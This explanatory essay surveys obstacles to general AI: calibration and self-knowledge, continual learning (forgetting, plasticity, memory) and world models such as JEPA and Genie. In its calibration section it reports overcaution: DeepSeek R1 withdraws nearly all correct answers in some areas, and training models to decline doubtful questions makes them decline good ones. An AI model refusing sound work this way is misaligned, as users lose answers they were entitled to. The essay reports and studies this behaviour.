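Astra's much lower score with the standard harness suggests that unreliability can also come from losing track of the task. The individual moves were no harder in that run, so most of the shortfall seems to have come from poor records. A developer can fix this without improving the model.

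Hassabis doubts that keeping everything in the context window is a lasting solution. He told Y Combinator that today's systems put important facts, trivia and errors alike into it, which he called "pretty brute force". He estimates that a window of a million tokens holds only about 20 minutes of live video. Even with a perfect memory, a system would still have to find the item that matters for the decision at hand.

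Claude Haiku's mistake with its farm was to stick to the plan, so better memory wouldn't have helped there either. Akinrele and colleagues list sticking to goals and adapting plans as separate gaps, but fixing one can make the other worse. An agent trained never to stray from its goal will also be slow to abandon a plan that has stopped making sense.

The game results suggest that the gap has narrowed a good deal for tasks of moderate length. ARC Prize's human testers played the games in 90-minute sessions, so even a perfect score can't show how a model would handle the days or weeks of independent work that Amodei includes in his definition of powerful AI.

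### Knowing one's own limits

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Akinrele and colleagues report that models are often not well calibrated. Rewording a question can change a model's stated confidence without changing whether its answer is correct. A phrase like "I'm fairly sure" may also reflect how people usually write more than any estimate of the odds.

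One method, called semantic entropy, estimates a model's uncertainty by collecting several answers to the same question and measuring how much they differ in meaning, rather than asking the model to rate its own confidence. If ten answers all name the same city, the answer is probably reliable, and if they name six cities, it is a guess. A model may also give the same wrong answer every time, which this method would not detect.

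Good self-knowledge would be valuable even if accuracy didn't improve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. If it then withdrew 15 of its 20 wrong answers and 5 of its right ones, 75 of the remaining 80 answers, or 94%, would be correct. This model would score about 69 points on Cacioli's scale (75% of the wrong answers withdrawn, minus 6% of the right ones). The top-ranked model in his test averaged 39.

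Akinrele and colleagues found that efforts to make models decline doubtful questions often make them decline good ones too, and that learning to decline in one subject doesn't carry over well to others. DeepSeek's R1 was an extreme case of too much caution, withdrawing nearly all of its correct answers in some areas. A model that withdrew every answer would score no better on Cacioli's scale than one that withdrew none.

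Kriuk claims that making models larger doesn't reliably fix their calibration. Cacioli's ranking also suggests this, because the more accurate models tended to be worse at spotting their errors. But the comparison may be slightly unfair to more accurate models, because they make fewer mistakes, so each one counts for more in the score, and the remaining mistakes are likely the hardest to recognize. The gap is open, but nobody has measured its size reliably.

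It also affects the other two. An agent can't repair a mistake it hasn't detected, and a model can request help in an unfamiliar situation only if it detects that the situation is unfamiliar. It probably deserves priority if any of the three does.

### What a list of gaps can prove

Models have since met several items on the older lists. Adams and colleagues wanted a system that could pass the reading assessments children take at school, and GPT-5 gets full marks for reading and writing in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. One of the preschool tasks from Adams and colleagues concerned false beliefs. Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam has left, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. GPT-5 also gets full marks for working out what other people know and believe. Anyone can now give a language model one of the odd Frostbite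 goals, such as scoring as close to 300 as possible without going over, by typing a sentence.

These gaps were real, but many abilities improved together as developers trained larger models on more text and then used reinforcement learning, rather than closing the gaps one at a time. Pretraining gave the models something like the years of prior experience that the reviewer had said DQN lacked.

The older diagnosis was more accurate about the second lesson from Frostbite, which concerned speed of learning. EfficientZero, which later learned Atari games about as quickly as people do, builds a model of each game and uses it to plan, which is close to what Lake and colleagues had recommended.

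If many gaps can close together, they may have a single cause. Kriuk argues that most of the seven problems are failures to adapt. On this view, poor self-knowledge is a failure to adapt confidence to competence, and misreading an instruction is a failure to adapt its interpretation to the context. Some of this is only wording, because one can describe nearly any mistake as a failure to adapt to something.

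Kriuk also gives a more precise definition, in which a system is adaptive to the extent that it performs well on varied tasks without any settings chosen by people, such as the size of the network or the speed of training. Kriuk thinks scaling hardly helps with this, because a language model given a problem that suits a decision tree, a simple branching set of rules, doesn't turn into one. The network's structure does stay the same, but the model's method can change to suit the problem. When Astra could run code, it wrote a new program for each part of a game.

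Checking which abilities improve together is a better way to look for a common cause. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, scores for mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning rose sharply in the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, while scores for long-term memory storage and avoiding made-up facts stayed at zero. Two models are a small sample, but lasting learning and self-knowledge look like separate problems that the methods of those years did not solve.

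Whether an item on these lists is necessary depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis says AGI must have every human cognitive capability, so any such capability he names is necessary by definition. Under OpenAI's economic definition, the Einstein test would be far too strict, because almost no workers could pass it. Adams and colleagues suspected that their list was neither necessary nor sufficient.

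The lists are most reliable as records of what the newest systems got wrong. Adams and colleagues wrote soon after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and complained that engineers would have to reprogram much of it for any other field. Lake and colleagues had DQN in mind. Neither group listed a tendency to make up convincing facts, presumably because no system of the time could write a convincing page. Today's lists probably omit problems that will appear only in more capable models.

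The rule of thumb from 2012 implies that a system with 90% of the abilities is nearly finished. But Adams and colleagues also passed on a warning from the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that gives a reason to distrust such percentages. A design that meets some of the requirements may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing what it already has. Hassabis is confident that this won't happen to language models. He told Y Combinator that he couldn't imagine current methods turning out to be a dead end, and put the chance that AGI still needs one or two big new ideas at about 50%.

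In October, Hassabis moved his forecast for AGI from around 2030 to 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). The article still gives the gaps he named in April as the obstacles. The forum post had already argued that his dates didn't fit his list, since researchers have worked on most of these problems for decades. It proposes asking people to forecast each gap separately, and suggests they might then predict later dates for AGI.

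If five gaps each have a 70% chance of closing by 2030, and they close independently, the chance that all five close is 17%. If a single advance would close all of them, the chance remains 70%. Forecasters who agree on the odds for each gap can therefore still disagree widely about the chance of AGI by 2030, because they disagree about how closely the gaps are connected.

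## Why do AI models stop learning after training, and how might that change?

Four of the five lists of gaps include lasting learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for it. The immediate reason models stop learning is that companies freeze their weights before release. A user can correct a model's mistake, but the correction exists only in the context window and is lost when the conversation ends, unless the harness saves it in a note.

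Continual learning means learning new things after deployment and retaining them without forgetting old ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, treats persistence as the essential requirement and accepts learning stored either in updated weights or in external memory that the system can write to. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the system to keep updating for as long as it runs, without being reset or told which task it faces or when the task changes. A model that keeps good notes in external memory meets the survey's standard but probably not the stricter one, because each new session resets everything except the notes.

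Letting a model keep learning after training usually works badly. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, explain that new data tend to change a trained network either too much or too little. To add a lot of new data, developers have mostly discarded the old network and trained another on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. A network that keeps training instead can lose what it knew, as well as its ability to learn.

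### Catastrophic forgetting

Even a network with one weight, w, can show how old knowledge disappears. Suppose its error, or loss, is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A brings w to 1, where A's loss is 0.

Training on B then moves w in small steps down the slope of B's loss, which is 2(w + 1). At w = 1 the slope is 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls by 0.4, to 0.6. The next step takes it to 0.28, and it eventually settles at −1. B's loss is now 0, but A's has risen from 0 to 4, because the training procedure does not take task A into account. Researchers call this loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting.

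One remedy is to penalize moving away from the old value. Training then minimizes (w + 1)² + k(w − 1)², where k sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at w = (k − 1)/(k + 1).

| k | Final w | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

No value of k gets both losses to zero, because the tasks need conflicting values of the same weight. A real network has billions of weights, so the conflict is less severe. If A depends mostly on some weights and B can be learned with others, training on B can leave A's weights unchanged. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method based on this idea, in effect gives each weight its own k. It restricts changes to important parameters, as *Test-Time Adaptation of Reasoning Strategies with Bayesian Nonparametric Memory* (2026) notes.

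Small modern language models still forget badly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught a four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts. Some questions required applying a fact, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when training repeated the same statement of each fact, and 46% when training used 24 varied examples of each fact.

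In a separate experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more. How well it retained the first fact depended much more on how they taught the later facts than on how they taught the first. The model correctly answered 8% or 9% of the questions about the first fact when they taught the later ones through repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they used varied examples. Some of the forgetting was also only partial. Training on a fact raises the probability the model assigns to a sentence stating it, and for facts on which the model later failed every question, a median of 69% of that increase remained.

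### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this with ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, they trained the network on 1,200 pictures and tested it on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean the network was learning less well.

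Early on, the network got up to 88% right. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or even worse than, a linear network, a far simpler kind that can only add up weighted inputs. A simulated ant-like robot also lost its ability to walk after about 3 million training steps, even though the floor hadn't changed. In both cases, many of the network's units (its neuron-like parts) had gone dormant, and others had become near-copies of one another.

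Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds some housekeeping to ordinary training:

1. Take a normal training step.
2. Update a usefulness score for every unit. The score is a running average of the size of the unit's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, so a unit that barely affects the next layer scores low.
3. Once in a while, pick the unit with the lowest score and give it new random incoming weights. Set its outgoing weights to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does.
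4. Protect the new unit for a set number of steps, since with zero outgoing weights it would otherwise be the next to go.

Replacements are rare. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. With this change, the network kept learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also worked well on ImageNet, but less well for the ant.

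These networks were small by today's standards, and the researchers said that a systematic study of large language models would cost too much. A later paper, *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers never lose plasticity. Such networks are too limited to be much use, so the paper looks for designs that keep some of this linearity.

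Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, turned to language. They trained GPT-style models on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each full cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, eventually got slower at it. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after roughly this many 5-billion-token blocks:

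T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

A model ten times larger therefore lasts only 6.7 times longer. For a billion parameters, the formula gives about 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. The researchers conclude that increasing a model's size delays the problem but doesn't prevent it. They also found the problem in ordinary training on a fixed mixture of languages.

The formula is less alarming for the largest models. It predicts that a 400-billion-parameter model, about the size of the largest Llama 3, would decline at around 250 trillion tokens, some sixteen times what Meta used to train Llama 3. That model is more than a thousand times the size of any in the experiment, so the figure is only a rough guide. But it suggests that forgetting is the more urgent problem for the leading companies, while loss of plasticity would matter more for a system meant to learn for decades.

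### Keeping experience outside the weights

The simplest way around both problems is to leave the weights unchanged and keep everything the model has seen in its context window. When the window fills up, the harness can replace older parts of the record with a summary. Keeping a usable record was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to near perfect.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested this on longer and more realistic work. In one task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and it scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database is reorganized, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The other tasks include software engineering, poker and forecasting disease outbreaks.

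The benchmark compares each system with the same system starting fresh on every problem. Its gain is the improvement as a share of the room for improvement, so a system that rises from 20 to 40 points out of 100 has a gain of 20/80, or 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with its full history in context. The same model gained 23.9% in Claude Code, a harness that compacts automatically, so compaction may reduce the gain only slightly. Many systems persisted in early mistakes even after feedback exposed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released better models, which may correct their mistakes more readily.

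External memory lets an AI system keep information beyond its context window. The system writes notes to files as it works, and the harness later retrieves those that seem relevant. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the difficulty as deciding what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next. Anthropic's approach includes a process it calls "dreaming", which organizes the notes and corrects mistakes in them.

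Saving more notes does not necessarily help a model perform better. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an experiment in which an older model accumulated 413 memory files, while a newer one kept 10 and got much further. The newer model saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out what it could see without notes. Retrieval can also fail. Another system had a stored rule for every puzzle that recurred, but it chose only six memory entries before seeing each task, and the right rule was among them in 40 of 154 cases.

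Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but in their tests with GPT-5.4, one memory system did slightly better. Mem0, which extracts and retrieves short memories, gained 20.2%, while full history gained 20.1%. A system that maintained a written playbook gained only 8.6%, at more than three times the cost. The tasks have only tens of problems each, which favors keeping the full history, and an assistant that works for a company for two years couldn't do that.

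### Putting experience into the weights

A company can also collect records of a model's work, pick out the useful ones and train the next version on them. The main risk of this retraining on experience is that the model forgets old skills. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes training an eight-billion-parameter model on three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, financial questions and biology. The best method for keeping old skills was self-distillation, which penalizes the new version of the model for departing from the previous version's answers. It was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

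The penalty serves the same purpose as k and has the same drawback. On facts that had changed on Wikipedia, self-distillation was slow to replace the old ones, a failure the researchers call "catastrophic memorizing". Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts best, though it was sensitive to errors in the reward. Rewriting the prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged, also led to forgetting. One such method gained almost 40 points on the financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

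Training can also make a model better at using notes. Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with a fixed set of notes raised accuracy by 7 to 20 points, enough to beat leading models that had the same notes. Engram works on AI memory and has an interest in this result, but it makes sense, because even a model with well-organized notes has to learn which ones to consult.

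Some researchers want to update a model's weights after every task while it is in use. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks, including fixing bugs in one software project and repairing queries to one database. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and an automatic grader scored them. Reinforcement learning then adjusted a small set of add-on weights. Only attempts made before the model had adapted to a task counted toward the result for that task.

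The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without adaptation, 49.4% with past attempts in its context, and 51.6% with weight updates as well. Context therefore provided about nine-tenths of the improvement. With past experience in its context, the model looked fewer things up, but it also tended to skip checking its work on the current task. The weight updates, made through reinforcement learning, restored some of that checking. This setting favors weight updates, however, because few real jobs offer 16 tries and an automatic grader.

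The remaining idea is to let parts of a system learn at different speeds. In the one-weight example, a step size of 0.1 moved w from 1 to 0.6 in one step, while a step size of 0.001 would have moved it only to 0.996. A network with both fast and slow weights could adapt quickly with the fast ones and keep old lessons in the slow ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested a simple version, in which a few weights change with each input and then reset. The model didn't steadily improve, which is unsurprising because nothing transferred lessons from the fast weights to the slow ones.

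### Sutton's alternative

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and one of the researchers behind continual backpropagation, thinks AI models shouldn't have a separate training phase. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), which he wrote with colleagues at the University of Alberta, describes an agent that learns at every time step for as long as it runs. The parts that build its internal representations also keep running. The agent can learn more slowly about things that seem stable and speed up when they start to change.

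Sutton's OaK architecture (short for "Options and Knowledge") is a more specific design. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, and the system learns a separate step size for each weight. The agent also builds its own abstractions by picking out features of its experience, setting itself the problem of bringing each one about, and learning a skill, or "option", for doing so. A household robot might notice that doors can be open or shut, learn to open them, and then plan in terms of opening doors instead of moving motors.

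Sutton said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that nobody can build Oak yet, and that AGI might take five, ten or even twenty years (Hu, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*). Every component of Oak has to learn continually, so researchers must solve forgetting and loss of plasticity before the rest can work.

That same month, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn from experience as it happens, without storing or replaying data. The lab's distant goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about enough for a few light bulbs. Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants new ideas rather than adjustments to existing methods.

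In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the ideas behind continual backpropagation make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The 2024 experiments don't establish this. They tested whether a network could still learn, and in the one that added picture categories gradually, the researchers kept training on the old categories to exclude the effects of forgetting. Replacing only the least useful units may well help against forgetting, but that would need a separate test.

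According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton also argues that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it can imitate but can't evaluate its own output. That claim looks too strong now that Astra has helped solve open problems in mathematics, although many models are still poor at spotting their own errors.

### Is a breakthrough missing?

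Hassabis, Sutskever and Sutton all consider lasting learning to be missing from current systems. Sutton and Javed argue from the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can learn it all in advance, so it has to keep updating its approximations. The premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that the updates have to be made to a system's weights, since the system can update its notes just as easily.

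Notes are clearly better for facts at present. The model that remembered at most 46% of the invented facts would have answered about 91% of the questions with the relevant fact in its prompt, though the second figure uses a more lenient standard. Notes also suit information specific to one employer, such as the layout of a database or the name of the person who approves invoices. Retraining can then handle lessons that are useful to everyone.

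Skills are the harder case because people can't write down everything they learn from practice. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of the situations it tested. Retraining every few months doesn't fully solve the problem either. An assistant that struggles with an unusual kind of work in January may not improve until April, and may never improve if only one customer does that work and won't share its records. Kriuk also objects that prompts, fine-tuning and retrieval all leave people to choose what to change and how, though this objection is less persuasive now that models have begun to manage their own notes.

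Notes and frequent retraining can probably do more than Sutton allows. They could be enough to meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, since much paid work applies known skills to new cases. They are less likely to meet Hassabis's definition, which includes every human cognitive ability. Methods that update a model's weights haven't had a fair test, because the experiments used models of four to nine billion parameters, and the same methods may work better or worse on large models. Outside researchers can't change the weights of the leading commercial models.

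### Testing a model that changes

A company's safety tests apply only to the weights it tested. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that an update that helps with one task can hurt others, so a model that learns in use would need to be tested repeatedly. If a thousand customers each had a copy that updated daily, the company would have a thousand new versions to check every day. It could run a short automatic test after each update and undo any update that failed, which is easy when the changes are stored in add-on weights. But a short test will miss rare failures, which are often the dangerous ones. Retraining every few months produces far fewer versions and leaves time to examine each.

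A bad note can also mislead a model, but a person can read and delete it. Weights are harder to inspect or correct. If they contained a customer's secret, the model's failure to answer questions about it wouldn't prove that the secret was gone, since the facts that Qwen3 appeared to have forgotten left a measurable trace.

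## Does general intelligence need a model of the physical world?

Language models learn mostly from text, and better memory wouldn't change that. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for 12 years, considers this reliance on text their main weakness. He argues that human-level AI needs a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what its actions will do. In his view, the system should learn most of this model by watching the physical world.

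People use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) notes that they apply it to video generators, simulators and even systems that choose actions without predicting anything explicitly.

### Planning by prediction

Suppose a robot's hand is 10 cm to the left of a cup. With a world model, the robot can plan in four steps:

1. Propose some actions, such as moving 5 cm left, 5 cm right or 10 cm right.
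2. Predict the result of each. Here the hand would end up 15 cm, 5 cm or 0 cm from the cup.
3. Score each result by its distance from the goal and choose the best, which is 10 cm right.
4. Carry out that action, look again and repeat, so that one bad prediction doesn't ruin the whole attempt.

Many robots instead use a policy, which turns camera images directly into movements. This is faster because there is no search. But if a policy has learned by copying demonstrations, a small mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered.

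Planning gets harder as plans get longer. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans. Each prediction also builds on the one before, so errors accumulate.

### Learning from text, video or features

A language model can pick up a world model from text because text is full of actions and their consequences. Zhu points out that if a record alternates between actions and observations, learning to predict the next word trains a model to predict both. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of Othello moves, developed an internal representation of the board. GPT-6 Astra wrote symbolic models of the rules of unfamiliar games. But a plausible continuation can be inaccurate, and Zhu warns that ordinary text training doesn't guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long periods.

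Another approach is to train a model to predict the next frames of a video. The internet has plenty of video, but almost none of it records the forces and movements that caused what happened. A model trained only on such video learns what usually happens next, which is less useful to a robot than knowing what would happen if it pushed something. One remedy is to train a second model to infer the action from the frames before and after it. Google DeepMind's first Genie model learned a set of action codes from unlabeled video, though someone would still have to translate such codes into commands for a real robot.

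LeCun prefers to predict abstract features, which are lists of numbers that summarize an image. His design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

### How JEPA works

LeCun uses driving to explain why JEPA doesn't predict pixels. A driver has to anticipate what other cars will do, but doesn't need to know where each leaf on a roadside tree will be. A model that has to reproduce every pixel uses much of its capacity on the leaves, which nobody can predict. JEPA can leave them out of its features.

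V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained at Meta on more than a million hours of video, learns as follows:

1. The training program hides patches of a video clip.
2. A neural network called an encoder turns the visible part into features.
3. A second copy of the encoder turns the complete clip into features, which serve as the target.
4. Another network, the predictor, estimates the target features of the hidden patches.
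5. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to shrink the difference between estimate and target.

In symbols, training minimizes

|P(E(x), Δ) − E′(y)|

where x is the clip with patches missing, y is the complete clip, Δ marks the positions of the missing patches, E is the encoder, E′ is its second copy and P is the predictor.

A system that predicts an encoder's output can reach zero error without learning anything, a failure called collapse. If the encoder outputs 7 for every image, the predictor can always output 7 too. Collapse can't happen when the system predicts pixels, because the camera determines the correct output.

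V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse, in which both encoders give the same output for every input, by not training the second encoder directly. Instead, the second encoder's weights slowly follow a running average of the first's. This works in practice, even though constant outputs would still get a perfect score. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an alternative called VICReg, which penalizes features that vary by less than a set amount from image to image. This rules out constants. It also penalizes dependence between features, which discourages copies.

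*LeJEPA* (2025) pushes the features toward a bell-shaped cloud that spreads equally in all directions, and proves that this shape minimizes the worst-case error on later tasks. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found that the method doesn't produce that shape and argue that the target is too strict. Their looser version matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image test with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

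An encoder that avoids collapse may still keep what is easy to predict, such as the table, and drop the small screw that the robot has to pick up. To address this, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained their model in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* to work out which action came between two sets of features, and to match the features to the robot's physical position and motion. The model succeeded in 87% to 100% of attempts on three of four benchmark tasks.

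### LeCun's blueprint and his company

JEPA is one part of a larger design. In a position paper, LeCun (2022) proposed an architecture for autonomous machines with six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts what could happen next.
- The cost module calculates a single number for the system's "discomfort". Part of it is hard-wired, and a trainable part, the critic, predicts future discomfort.
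- The actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest expected cost.
- Short-term memory stores current and predicted states, with their costs.
- The configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

LeCun also wanted to stack several JEPAs. If a cook were making crêpes, a high-level model would predict that the cook will fetch flour, mix a batter and fry it. A low-level model would predict hand movements over fractions of a second. Each high-level step would become a goal for the level below. This would make long plans manageable, because the system could choose among a few large steps before working out the small ones.

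Much of this has not been built. V-JEPA 2 has perception, a world model and a search for actions, but its cost function measures only the distance between the predicted features and the features of an image of the goal. In 2022 Meta AI left open how to train the critic and the configurator. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA whose encoder and predictor are trained together, can plan only a short way ahead, and its developers suggest adding a hierarchy in future work.

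LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from backers including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The company's statement, *Real World. Real Intelligence* (2026), argues that generative methods don't work well on sensor data because so much of it is unpredictable. An encyclopedia article, *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*, says AMI expects to have no product to sell for about five years and names Nabla, which makes software for doctors, as its first partner. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that LeCun has said the company's prototypes have "some level of common sense", a claim too vague for outsiders to check.

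At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but a dead end for reaching real intelligence. He usually cites how badly machines do at ordinary physical skills as evidence. In 2022 he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems needed millions or billions of labeled examples and still drove less reliably.

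The teenager, like the human players of Frostbite, starts with years of experience. LeCun would agree, since he argues that those years supplied a world model. The dispute is therefore about which kind of earlier experience a machine needs. The quantity of visual data doesn't settle this, because consecutive video frames are usually almost identical.

### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind is pursuing the generative approach that AMI rejects. Its Genie models generate scenes that a user or an AI agent can move around in. Genie 2, from December 2024, kept a world consistent for 10 to 20 seconds, and Genie 3, from August 2025, did so for about a minute, according to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) announced a version with sound, more advanced physics, natural human motion and steering by Google's Gemini models.

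Generated worlds can give agents practice that would be slow or dangerous in reality. Waymo, the self-driving car company, adapted Genie 3 in February 2026 to simulate rare situations on the road. More broadly, the survey *World Models* (2026) explains that there is a lot of ordinary video but very little data from robots, and that a good simulator could help make up the difference.

Zhu also argues for predicting images because a model can learn much more from each example if it predicts both the image and the robot's action. A robot arm's action may consist of only seven numbers, while an image can have millions of pixel values. Some models trained this way can then act without generating video, which avoids that computation while the robot is working.

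The obvious objection is that a generated world can look realistic but get the physics wrong. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* makes this point about Google's description of Genie 4 as a "key stepping stone" to AGI. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving, likewise says it is unclear whether video generators reliably capture physical laws. A viewer may not notice that a glass falls slightly too slowly, but a robot that learned to catch glasses in that world would miss real ones.

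Planning by generating video also takes a lot of computing time. Assran and colleagues compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, on the same robot arm. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, with 80 candidates per round of search. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds with 800 candidates per round, making it about 150 times faster per candidate. Cosmos failed every attempt to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with a cup and 50% with a box. However, Cosmos was a much larger model, and the researchers had to adapt it to robot control themselves. The test also provides little evidence about using generated worlds for practice, where nobody has to wait for each action.

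### How well JEPA robots plan

To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues added a predictor to V-JEPA 2 and trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the system in two labs that were not in the training data, with ten attempts at each task in each lab. It grasped a cup in 65% of attempts and a box in 25%. Octo, a policy that copies demonstrations, succeeded in 15% and 0% of attempts. However, the researchers helped V-JEPA 2 by trying several camera positions until they found a good one and, for pick-and-place tasks, by supplying pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final one.

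*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) removes the intermediate pictures. Its largest model has 8 billion parameters and learned from 6,692 hours of recorded actions across 12 kinds of robot. The paper compares it with π0-FAST and π0.5, two policies that follow written instructions.

| Success rate on a real arm | RoboJEPA, 4 billion | RoboJEPA, 8 billion | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
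| Grasp an object | 60% | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 30% | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick up and place | 21% | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The planner did better than the policies on the simple tasks but worse on the hardest one. Zholus and colleagues treat the policies as reference points rather than direct competitors, because a picture of the goal and a written instruction give a robot different information. Even so, a robot that fails to put things away three times out of four is too unreliable for use in a kitchen.

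More computing power helped in a fairly predictable way. In simulation, models learned to move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and to do so while holding an object after about three times as many. Reaching around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²², and pushing an object toward a target took about 10²². Zholus and colleagues fitted the prediction error to this formula:

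error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the amount of computation, E is the error that would remain however large C became, and A, α and γ are constants. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models. It also suggested that the models' errors were already close to E, so more computation with the same data and method would reduce them only a little. But training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered E and made planning around obstacles much more reliable.

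### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Figure, an American robotics company, tested its humanoid robots in 30 rented homes in September 2026. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. They had practiced these tasks elsewhere, but not in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, and any safety intervention by a person counted as failure.

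Figure's Helix 2.5 model succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A version that was not pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behavior, but had the same design, hardware and task data, succeeded in 9%. Figure ran the test itself, though its chief executive, Adcock (2026), posted four hours of footage.

This result partly supports LeCun. Helix 2.5 started from random weights and was pretrained entirely on human behavior, whereas the previous Helix started from a model trained on images and language. So experience of the physical world can evidently replace pretraining on text, at least for housework. But the improvement came from more data, not from a new architecture like the one LeCun proposes.

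Language models can also direct robots. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected OpenAI's Astra, without extra training, to a humanoid with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object and opening a drawer. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away cartons that had gone bad in a kitchen it had never seen. It also fetched medicine that was out of view, using images it had stored earlier. Two demonstrations are too few to show how often the system would succeed, but they suggest that a language model may learn enough about kitchens from its training to choose a robot's actions, as long as other software controls the movements.

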